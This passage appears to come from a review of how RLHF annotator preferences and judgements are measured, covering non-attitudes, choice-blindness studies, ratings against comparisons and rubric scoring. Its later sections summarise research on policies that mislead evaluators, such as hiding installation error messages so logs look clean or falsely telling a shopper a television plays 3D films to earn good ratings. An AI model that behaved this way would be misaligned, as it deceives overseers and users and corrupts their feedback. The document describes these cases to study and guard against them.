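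Researchers can detect inattentive annotators by including pairs with a known answer. Dandekar and colleagues included one pair in which a car crashed into a guardrail and another in which a car ran a red light, and removed anyone who did not strongly and confidently prefer the normal drive. A similar pair for the burn question would catch people who aren't reading, but it would also catch annotators who believe butter helps burns.

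A developer can look for hidden context by comparing the fitted scores with the actual choices. In the example with X, Y and Z, the scores predict that X will beat Z 78% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. In a large dataset, noise would not explain that gap. For a summary measure, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, then calculate the share of the total variation that comes from differences between answers. That share was 0.89 for Anthropic's helpfulness data, 0.77 for its harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low share shows that something is missing from the data, but not what it is.

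Annotators' beliefs about the system are easier to correct than to detect. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing annotators samples of the current policy's behaviour before they start. They warn that the samples have to be representative, since a developer could steer the labels by choosing flattering ones. Collecting a small part of the data with a different question or different annotator training would show how much the procedure affects the labels.

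None of these checks would flag the choice of butter over toothpaste, because the annotators could be consistent, attentive and unanimous, and the scores would fit their choices perfectly. To detect the problem, the developer has to ask whether either answer is acceptable, or add an answer of known quality to the pair.

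## Whether the preference existed before the question was asked

Survey researchers and psychologists have long known that people will answer questions on which they had no view beforehand. An annotator who has never wondered how long advice about burns should be can still choose between the detailed answer, A, and the short answer, B, because the form requires a choice. The Boltzmann choice model treats her choice as a noisy reading of a reward function she had before she saw either answer. Two studies from 2026 look for answers like hers in the kind of data developers use to train language models.

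### Four origins of the same click

Suppose she chooses A. The dataset records the same choice whether it reflects a settled preference, a constructed preference, a non-attitude or a measurement artefact. If her preference is settled, she wanted warning signs in medical advice before anyone asked, and she would choose A again next month even if the question were worded differently. If it is constructed, she forms it while answering. She might notice the warning signs today because her son recently burned his hand, and on another day notice only the answer's length. With a non-attitude, she has no opinion and picks A because she has to pick something. A measurement artefact comes from the procedure, for example if she misreads the instructions or hits the wrong button.

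The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with ten if they had all tossed coins. Their answers about which party they supported were much more stable, so careless interviewing probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency. Gradual changes of mind don't explain it well either, because answers four years apart matched almost as well as answers two years apart. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these policies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

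Some of the evidence that people construct their preferences comes from "preference reversals", which Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported in 1971 and describe in *The Construction of Preference*. When people choose between two gambles, many take the one that will probably win a small sum. When they price each gamble, many of the same people ask more for the one with a small chance of a large sum. Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions about equally often, but these mostly go one way. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking put the options in a different order. Simon (2008) reports the suggestion that preferences are "more like the product of architecture than of archaeology", and says that people also change their preferences while they are deciding.

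A constructed preference can still be useful evidence. The user with a burned finger also forms her view of the answer as she first reads it, so an annotator's quick reaction might predict hers quite well. A quick reaction is a weaker guide when developers want a considered view on something like how a chatbot should discuss abortion, because different wording could have produced a different reaction.

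Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences. If an annotator's answer to an identical question changes, they suspect a non-attitude. If it changes only when the wording does, they suspect a constructed preference. They accept that an unstable constructed preference can look exactly like a non-attitude. Consistency doesn't prove much by itself either, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will also answer consistently.

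### Similar prompts with different scores

Most preference datasets can't be used for this test because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats and near-repeats in two datasets of numerical ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the first, PRISM, from 1,500 people in conversation with 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts and rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

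The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 150 requests that somebody might send to a chatbot. A hundred annotators scored the requests for harm from 0 to 100, without seeing any answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept pairs of ratings by the same annotator if the two prompts had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, on a measure where identical texts get 1. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

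| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference over all matched pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Both percentages include ratings that ought to differ. PRISM matched pairs by prompt, but participants were rating answers, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. Someone who rates a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same prompt 40 is doing the task correctly. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix that uses a much wider pool puts it at 55%. The average difference of 23.7 points fits 55% better than 19.9%, because if four pairs in five differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average.

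PluriHarms has a similar problem, because Li and colleagues wrote variants of the same request that were meant to differ in harm. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the pairs differed in harm. One pair, for example, has a request about how a school records grades and another about what personal details it holds about its pupils. By their breakdown, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent observations seem to come from annotators who scored the two requests in such a pair more than 15 points apart in the expected direction.

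The other three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent, are a better test. Annotators' scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. These larger gaps occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for two requests for help tampering with a nuclear reactor. One annotator gave the reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. Wording probably affected these judgements, but three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate. Some annotators may also have thought the reactor requests implied different intentions, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power.

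#### The 44 repeated items

For the strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They then read each case and assigned a cause:

| Cause | Cases | Average difference in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
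| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only inconsistent cases, because a pair had to differ by at least 15 points to be among the 44. The table therefore can't show what share of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

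The causes are also the researchers' interpretations. They usually diagnosed a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reasonable preference someone might have about the exchange. They put all 18 cases with greetings and similar pleasantries in that group, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the other 18. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from the rule they used to assign cases. A preference about greetings is easy to imagine, since participants were asked for six conversations each and someone could find "How can I help you today?" friendly in the first and tiresome by the last.

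Some of the repeats may have appeared together rather than at different times. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and the model could produce the same text twice. A participant might then have marked one down for being a duplicate. In the opening turn, participants rated answers from up to four models together, so a score of 50 for a greeting could mean that it was average among the answers on that screen. It is unclear whether this happened in many of the 44 cases.

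PRISM also provides another check on whether preferences existed in advance. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had mattered in their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings. We would expect this if people worked out what they cared about during the conversation. But the average importance ratings for qualities such as factuality were between 86 and 89 out of 100, and when nearly everyone gives a high rating, there is little variation from which to predict their later ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences between conversations and models may also have contributed.

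#### The harm verdicts that flip

The most important claim in *Position* is that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, rather than using repeated items, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance of random groups of the same annotator's scores and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

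Suppose two annotators score five privacy requests, in order of seriousness. One gives them 80, 85, 85, 90 and 90, and the other gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their scores for other themes vary about equally, the second annotator has the higher ratio, even though her order is sensible and she might give the same scores next week. When a dataset's requests range from harmless to dangerous, the ratio partly measures how finely an annotator distinguishes between them.

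This could explain the other main result, that annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes annotators more permissive. Alternatively, strict annotators may give high scores to nearly everything in a worrying theme, while permissive ones save them for the worst requests.

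The researchers counted flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether its score exceeded 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 out of 150), so it appears to overstate the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would also flip some borderline requests, so the fair comparison is between the 17 flips and the number a random half would produce.

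### From ratings to comparisons

Most RLHF data consists of comparisons, and a person's choice between two answers can stay the same even when their ratings change. An annotator might score A and B at 87 and 60 today, then at 65 and 40 next week. Both ratings fall by at least 20 points, but A stays ahead. If the two answers are nearly equal, though, a shift of a few points is enough to reverse the order. Kirk and colleagues accept that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a ranking.

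Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people who were making comparisons, using a method adapted from psychology called choice blindness. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four trials per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so by this measure 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people objected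 to none of their four.

"Unnoticed" here means that the written justification did not mention a swap. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described it in the questionnaire but had never objected at the time, so some participants may have noticed and kept quiet, perhaps because they assumed the website had made a mistake.

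#### What an unnoticed swap says about the label

Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences reflect stable internal states. But the swap took place after the choice, so the result isn't evidence that participants had no preference when they chose. A participant may have chosen A over B for a good reason, forgotten the exact wording while the page changed, and then accepted B as the answer she had picked. That is evidence of weak memory, or of weak access to her own reasons. An ordinary pipeline would have saved her original click, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the click was wrong.

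The written justifications partly support this reading. When participants didn't notice the swap, their reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen more often than the one on the screen. Of the 200 swapped trials, 69 had reasons that matched the original choice, and 42 had reasons that matched the swapped answer. One participant praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the original choice. In another 71 trials, the reason was too vague to match either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

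The 42 remaining cases show that an annotator's explanation can be a poor guide to why she chose something. This matters more when a developer collects written reasons or asks annotators why they disagreed than when the developer uses only their choices.

Wu also cites earlier experiments in which false feedback changed people's later choices between faces. This is better evidence for constructed preferences, because being misinformed about a choice made a few minutes ago should not change a settled preference. An equivalent test for annotators would show them the original pair again after the swap, but Wu did not do this and lists the stability of repeated choices as a question for future work. The paper's reward model experiments reverse labels deliberately, so they show the damage that wrong labels would cause, not how often annotators produce them.

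Swaps may be harder to notice in this study than in professional annotation, where the software often keeps both answers on the screen. Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality, and someone who barely preferred A has little reason to object when the page shows B as her choice.

### Noise, carelessness or no preference

One could reply to Ghafouri and colleagues that developers can already handle unstable answers, since a reward model can include a separate reliability for each annotator and effects for particular prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that this treats different problems as points on one scale, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same. The choice model can express that difference by setting beta to zero for a non-attitude and adding a term for the effect of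 wording, but developers usually lack the repeated choices they would need to estimate these quantities.

A related reply is based on the random-utility reading of the choice model, in which a person's perception of each option varies from moment to moment. On this reading, an annotator who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and it is reasonable to train on that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, but want to distinguish this case from one where the annotator has no preference.

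Repeating the question helps less than one might hope in determining whether people already had a preference. Suppose annotators repeat their choices 65% of the time, as Converse's respondents did, and the two options are equally popular overall. This could be because 30% of annotators have settled preferences and 70% choose at random, or because everyone has a weak preference and follows it 77% of the time. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish these explanations, because under both, 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time separates them only slightly, with 39% giving the same answer every time under the first explanation and 36% under the second.

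For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to know which account is right. If 30 annotators out of 100 have settled preferences and favour A by 24 to 6, and the other 70 choose at random, A should win by about 59 to 41. The Bradley-Terry score difference shrinks from 1.4 among the 30 to 0.4 among all 100, but A still correctly ranks above B. However, people without a preference may not choose at random. If B is shorter and 70% of those 70 annotators pick it to save reading, B wins by 55 to 45.

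Inattention is a simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings than either non-attitudes or constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content, but neither point rules out inattention. An attention check catches someone who isn't reading at all, but not someone whose mind wanders on the ninetieth of 150 requests. Attention probably varies with content too, since a greeting is the sort of thing people rate without thinking.

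Ghafouri and colleagues accept the most important limit on the argument, which is that they expect annotators to have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. An annotator who knows how to treat burns will choose the short correct answer over the butter answer today and next month, even if she had never thought about the question before. They are concerned with contested or unfamiliar questions, such as political neutrality or emotional support, and perhaps with choices like A against B, where both answers are good.

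#### Building repeats into the work

To measure how stable annotators' answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that she can't answer from memory. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to find people who click at random but too few to rank the others, because for somebody who would repeat her choice 75% of the time, 20 repeats give an estimate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Rewording the question for some of the repeats would test whether annotators form their preferences in response to the question, and an "unsure" button would let people without an opinion say so.

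### Whether demonstrations have the same problem

No published study appears to test whether an annotator's demonstrations reflect preferences she had before she began to write. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings and Wu studied choices between finished answers, so neither result applies directly to demonstrations.

People can hide a complete non-attitude more easily when they choose an answer than when they write one. Someone with no idea how to treat a burn can't write answer B at random, though she could paste it from elsewhere. But a writer makes many small decisions, and she probably had no view on most of them in advance. She may include a warning about ice because the prompt mentioned a freezer, or stop after two sentences because the previous prompt called for a short answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate these details along with the advice she cares about.

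A developer could test whether annotators already had a preference by giving them the same prompts again after two weeks and comparing the claims in the two answers, not the wording. If an annotator recommends cool water for a burn both times but mentions removing rings only once, the advice about water is the more stable part of her answer. She might still be recommending water out of habit, so the developer would also need to ask which of her two answers she prefers.

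## What an evaluator's judgement shows

When an annotator marks answer C, which recommends butter for burns, as harmful advice, she makes a claim about treating burns. That claim would be false if butter turned out to heal them, even if she was sincere. If she says that she prefers A to B, she is making a claim about herself, which can be false only if she misreports her preference. Reading a medical textbook might later change her preference, but the textbook couldn't show that she didn't have it when she reported it.

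A judgement in this sense needs a standard, such as medical accuracy, a rule against insults or a list of points that an answer should cover. The annotator can misread the answer or misunderstand the standard. She can also apply the standard perfectly when it has little to do with what users want. For example, C may well contain no spelling mistakes, but someone with a burned finger wouldn't want it for that reason.

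The format of an evaluator's response doesn't show whether she is stating a preference or making a judgement. Choosing the more accurate of two answers is a judgement, even though it is a comparison. A score of 6 out of 7 for overall quality is often a preference written as a number, because nothing specifies what a 6 requires. One way to tell is to ask her what would make her withdraw the score. If a burns guideline would, she was making a judgement. Many tasks call for both at once. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own subjective judgement, so a 6 in their data could be a preference or a judgement.

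The difference between a judgement and a preference matters most when people disagree. Two annotators who prefer different answers can both be reporting their preferences accurately. But if one thinks twenty minutes under the tap is right for a burn and the other thinks it is far too long, at least one of them is mistaken, and a burns specialist could say which.

A learner therefore needs a different model for judgements. The Boltzmann choice model describes how consistently a person picks what she values. For a verdict such as "harmful", the learner needs to know how often she is right:

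$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Here p is the share of answers that are harmful, h is the share of harmful answers that she flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that she flags. If 5% of answers are harmful, and she flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, a flagged answer has only a 32% chance of being harmful. If a second annotator with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 81%, provided their mistakes are independent. A developer can estimate h and f by having doctors check a sample. A plain preference can't be checked this way because it has no correct answer to compare against.

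### From a verdict to a training signal

Ratings are the simplest judgements to train on. Bansal and colleagues rescale each rating to a number a′ between 0 and 1, then minimise the squared error of the reward model's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2\Big]$$

where f(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, likewise use squared error for ratings and the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons, though with simulated feedback. Because the squared error depends on the level of a score, ratings of 1 out of 7 for both the butter answer and the toothpaste answer teach the reward model that both are bad, which a comparison between them could not. In exchange, the loss treats the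 step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and one person's 6 as equal to another's.

Researchers can also ask evaluators the narrower question of whether a chatbot broke a particular rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, describes how DeepMind did this to train Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot with 23 rules. Annotators received one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it and then judged whether it had. The team trained a separate model on these verdicts to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule, and used its output alongside an ordinary preference model in reinforcement learning. After training, people got Sparrow to break a rule in 8% of attempts, about a third of the rate for the model it started from. One rule prohibited medical advice. An annotator could correctly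 mark a reply as breaking that rule and still think it the best reply for the user, so her verdict would be evidence about whether the reply broke the rule, not about what she or the user wanted.

A rubric breaks a standard into several criteria, each with its own points. *HealthBench*, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is

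$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria it meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a physician writes a rubric for the burn question, with 5 points for recommending cool running water, 2 for saying twenty minutes, 2 for removing rings, 3 for listing warning signs, and −8 for recommending butter. Answer A scores 12 out of 12, B scores 5, and C scores −8. If the physician adds 8 points for answers of at most two sentences, B overtakes A by 13 to 12, although the medical facts haven't changed. Whether an answer mentions rings is a matter of fact, but the number of points for mentioning them depends on how much the physician values it, so the score partly reflects the physician's preferences.

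Developers can also train models on the kind of score that HealthBench uses for testing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did so in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), on questions in medicine and science. A language model used a reference answer to draft a rubric for each question, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another model checked which criteria the policy's answer met, and the weighted total became the reward. On HealthBench, this method scored about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on one overall mark from a model. No person judged the policy's answers, so human judgement entered the reward mainly through the reference answers.

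A verdict seems to depend less on who gives it when the question is narrower. In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators assessed models' answers to executive decision tasks by completing a checklist, scoring against a rubric and ranking the answers by preference. Different evaluators agreed with one another most on the checklist. The rankings agreed more closely with the rubric scores than either did with the checklist, so a rubric that asks for a mark on a broad quality may collect something close to a preference. Similarly, in *Prosa* (2026), three AI judges agreed on every rank when they used yes-or-no criteria, but not when they gave overall scores.

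Evaluators can also disagree when they have detailed instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean annotators, ten of them hired experts, scored answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and a reference answer worth a 5. The two annotators who scored each answer gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They tended to agree on which answers were poor but disagree on which were excellent, so their scores are more useful for filtering out bad answers than for finding the best ones.

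### Ratings against rankings

If a rating and a comparison both measure the quality of an answer, they should put two answers in the same order. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca, a small open model. Thirteen annotators rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's verdicts for each item, turned the ratings into an order and checked it against the direct comparison. The table gives percentages of all pairs:

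| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Ratings: first answer better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Ratings: second answer better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods agree only in the diagonal cells, which add up to 40.6%. In the paper's text, the disagreement is 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but the figures are swapped in its tables, so the human figure is probably 59.4%.

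Most disagreements between the two methods involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, they agreed about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

If one method gives a tie and the other a preference, that is weak evidence that they contradict each other. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so most answers got one of three scores, and two answers could easily both get a 6 even if everyone thought one was slightly better. People may also have to choose between answers that hardly differ. *Compare without Despair* (2024) includes two models' summaries of the same chat, and both say that Ursula got 93 on her French exam and that her friends congratulated her. Someone who has to choose between them may pick either one.

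Bansal and colleagues also measured how well annotators agreed when they did the same task, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. One person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time under that rule. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table above. Changing both the method and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because the table compares one combined verdict with another, which should reduce noise and raise agreement. The method probably still has some effect, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 58% figure.

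We can't tell from the annotators' explanations what that effect is. The paper's abstract describes people who rated dense answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. The main text gives an opposite example, in which some annotators chose an answer for its density when comparing and others marked it down for its density when rating.

Whether people compared or rated the answers still changed which reward model seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the ratings-trained model's picks won 39.2% of the time and the comparison-trained model's won 45.1%, against 33.9% for Alpaca alone. When people rated answers separately, the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear lead, and its picks improved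 on Alpaca by 4.3 points compared with 5 for the ratings-trained model's.

A cleaner test needs the same people to do both tasks. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, on qualities such as brushwork and composition. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they came from ratings (0.697). Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

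Each expert rated a painting once per quality but compared it with others about 24 times, and repetition alone reduces noise. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even with equal numbers of judgements. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points reduced the difference to 0.16. Comparisons were better for ordering the paintings, but ratings helped more in measuring how good they were. The results support using comparisons for matters of taste, though not necessarily for matters of fact.

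### Answers seen together and apart

A rating usually differs from a comparison in two ways. The annotator gives a different kind of response, and she sees one answer instead of two. Psychologists have separated these differences. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students imagined that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, but all of them said how much they would pay.

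In a second experiment, 112 students set salaries for programmers who would use a language called KY. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews this and many similar results.

| Option | Average offer when seen together | Average offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
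| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Programmer with 10 KY programs, grade average of 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| Programmer with 70 KY programs, grade average of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |

The order reversed in both experiments. The reversals are statistically strong, although the $4 gap between the dictionaries when each was seen alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), as could the gap between the programmers when they were seen together.

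Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without something to compare them with. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries. Hsee (1998) also found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken pieces, but only when each person saw just one of the sets.

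An annotator who reads only B may give it 7 out of 7, because nothing in it is wrong and she doesn't notice that it leaves out the rings. With A beside it, the omission is obvious. This benefit depends on people knowing which direction is better. Hsee and colleagues assume that they do, as with the number of entries in a dictionary. But if one answer says ten minutes under the tap and another says twenty, an annotator who knows nothing about burns can see the difference without knowing which to prefer. If she thinks that more is always better, seeing both answers will lead her to prefer forty minutes to twenty. Comparing answers also makes it easier to notice differences that don't matter, such as tone. Language models used as judges have this problem. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), making the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering flipped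 about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those from separate scores.

Bansal and colleagues asked people to rate two answers side by side, using the same 1 to 7 scale as for separate ratings. The resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing both answers together may explain the disagreement. However, the researchers don't report how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that even one person's scores for similar items can differ considerably.

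Whether an annotator should see one answer or both depends on what the developer wants to know. Most chatbot users see one answer, so rating answers separately may better predict their satisfaction. A user who reads only B won't notice that the advice about rings is missing, though her finger may swell around one. Showing an annotator both answers gives a better idea of what she would choose with more information.

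A rubric can give an evaluator the missing information without a second answer for comparison. Hsee and colleagues predict that people who know nothing about a scale will judge all values on it alike, people who know the neutral point will sort values into good and bad, and people who know the best and worst values will make finer distinctions. If a rubric says that guidelines recommend twenty minutes, an annotator can mark down an answer that says five without seeing another answer.

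### When a confident answer passes for a correct one

Most annotators can tell at once whether an answer reads well, but checking whether it is true takes work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how this affects quality scores. They had crowd workers rate the overall quality of answers from several language models, and separately had workers mark particular errors, such as false claims, contradictions, repetition and refusals to answer. They then used the marked errors to predict the scores. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them less than their importance would suggest.

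This could mean that people don't mind false statements much, or that they don't notice them. Another experiment supports the second explanation. Hosking and colleagues told a model to answer more or less assertively, then compared the workers' error reports with more careful expert annotations. The workers missed more of the factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They were answering a direct question about accuracy, so asking for a judgement instead of a preference didn't remove the bias. The comparison treated the experts' annotations as correct, so it can't show how often confidence misled the experts.

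Length may have a similar effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer than average received 5.56 more rating points, almost three times the effect of lists and headings. The analysis compared answers to the same prompts and controlled for which model wrote them. Longer answers may contain more useful content, so the result doesn't prove that readers were mistaken. Bansal and colleagues, however, found no link between length and either ratings or comparisons, perhaps because they limited answers to 128 tokens.

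Training can make such a weakness much worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to questions about long passages, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. After RLHF, the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs, while the models became no better at the tasks. In the earlier formula, h had fallen although the people and their instructions were the same. An evaluator error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date afterwards, because the policy now makes different mistakes.

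### Judging from a partial view

An evaluator may know the subject well and still not see enough of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using examples where an AI system installs software and the evaluator sees only the log, the text on her screen.

Suppose the installation works 70% of the time. A working installation is worth 10 points to her and a failed one is worth 0. One policy lets error messages appear, so she gives 10 to each clean log and 0 to each log with an error, for an average of 7. Another policy adds a command that hides errors. Every log is then clean, and if she takes a clean log to mean success, she gives it 10 every time. The software still works only 70% of the time, but she no longer knows when it has failed. Training on her scores would favour the second policy by three points. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive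 inflation. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because hiding errors raises the score.

The opposite problem arises when an evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose the installation works 90% of the time but leaves no log, and she takes the missing log to mean an even chance of success. She gives it 5, although its true value is 9. If the policy instead prints pages of detail to prove its success, reading them takes time worth one point, so its score and its true value are both 9 − 1 = 8. Her score has risen by three points while the true value has fallen by one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

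In both examples her verdict is reasonable given what she saw and believed, so other evaluators with the same view would give the same scores. If she knew that the second policy hid errors, she would value each clean log at 7, and the policy would gain nothing by hiding them. A learner could make that correction if it knew exactly what she could see and what she inferred from it. Lang and colleagues prove that this knowledge is sometimes enough to recover what she values, but that in other realistic cases several answers fit the data. If every log looks the same, even a developer who knows her beliefs can't tell which installations failed without running the program.

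Chatbot answers raise the same difficulty when they refer to something the annotator can't inspect. If an answer about burns cites a hospital's guideline that she can't open, she can judge only whether the advice plausibly follows it.

### Approval before the consequences

Sometimes an evaluator judges an answer before the relevant facts exist. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people then judge the answer by the outcome they expect, and that the answer can change what they expect. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a television can play 3D films, which it can't. If the assistant says it can, she buys the television and leaves a good rating, whereas the truth would disappoint her. A day after delivery, she would rate the truthful answer higher.

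They propose showing evaluators a plausible outcome before asking for feedback. They tested this with simulated customers in online shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, and then with human participants. Training on immediate feedback could raise users' satisfaction while leaving them worse off, and training on feedback given after a simulated outcome substantially reduced this problem. According to their analysis, showing an outcome helps even when the AI system itself predicts it, because the evaluator no longer relies on the expectation that the answer gave her.

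The method works well for a television, since the buyer soon learns whether it has the feature. It could mislead for a mild burn, because most mild burns heal whatever people put on them. A user who followed C might report a week later that the butter worked. A rating given after the event reflects the outcome, which depends partly on luck, and a bad outcome can follow good advice. A developer would need to compare many users who received different advice, as in a medical trial, or use a simulation that already contains the right medical knowledge.

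#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

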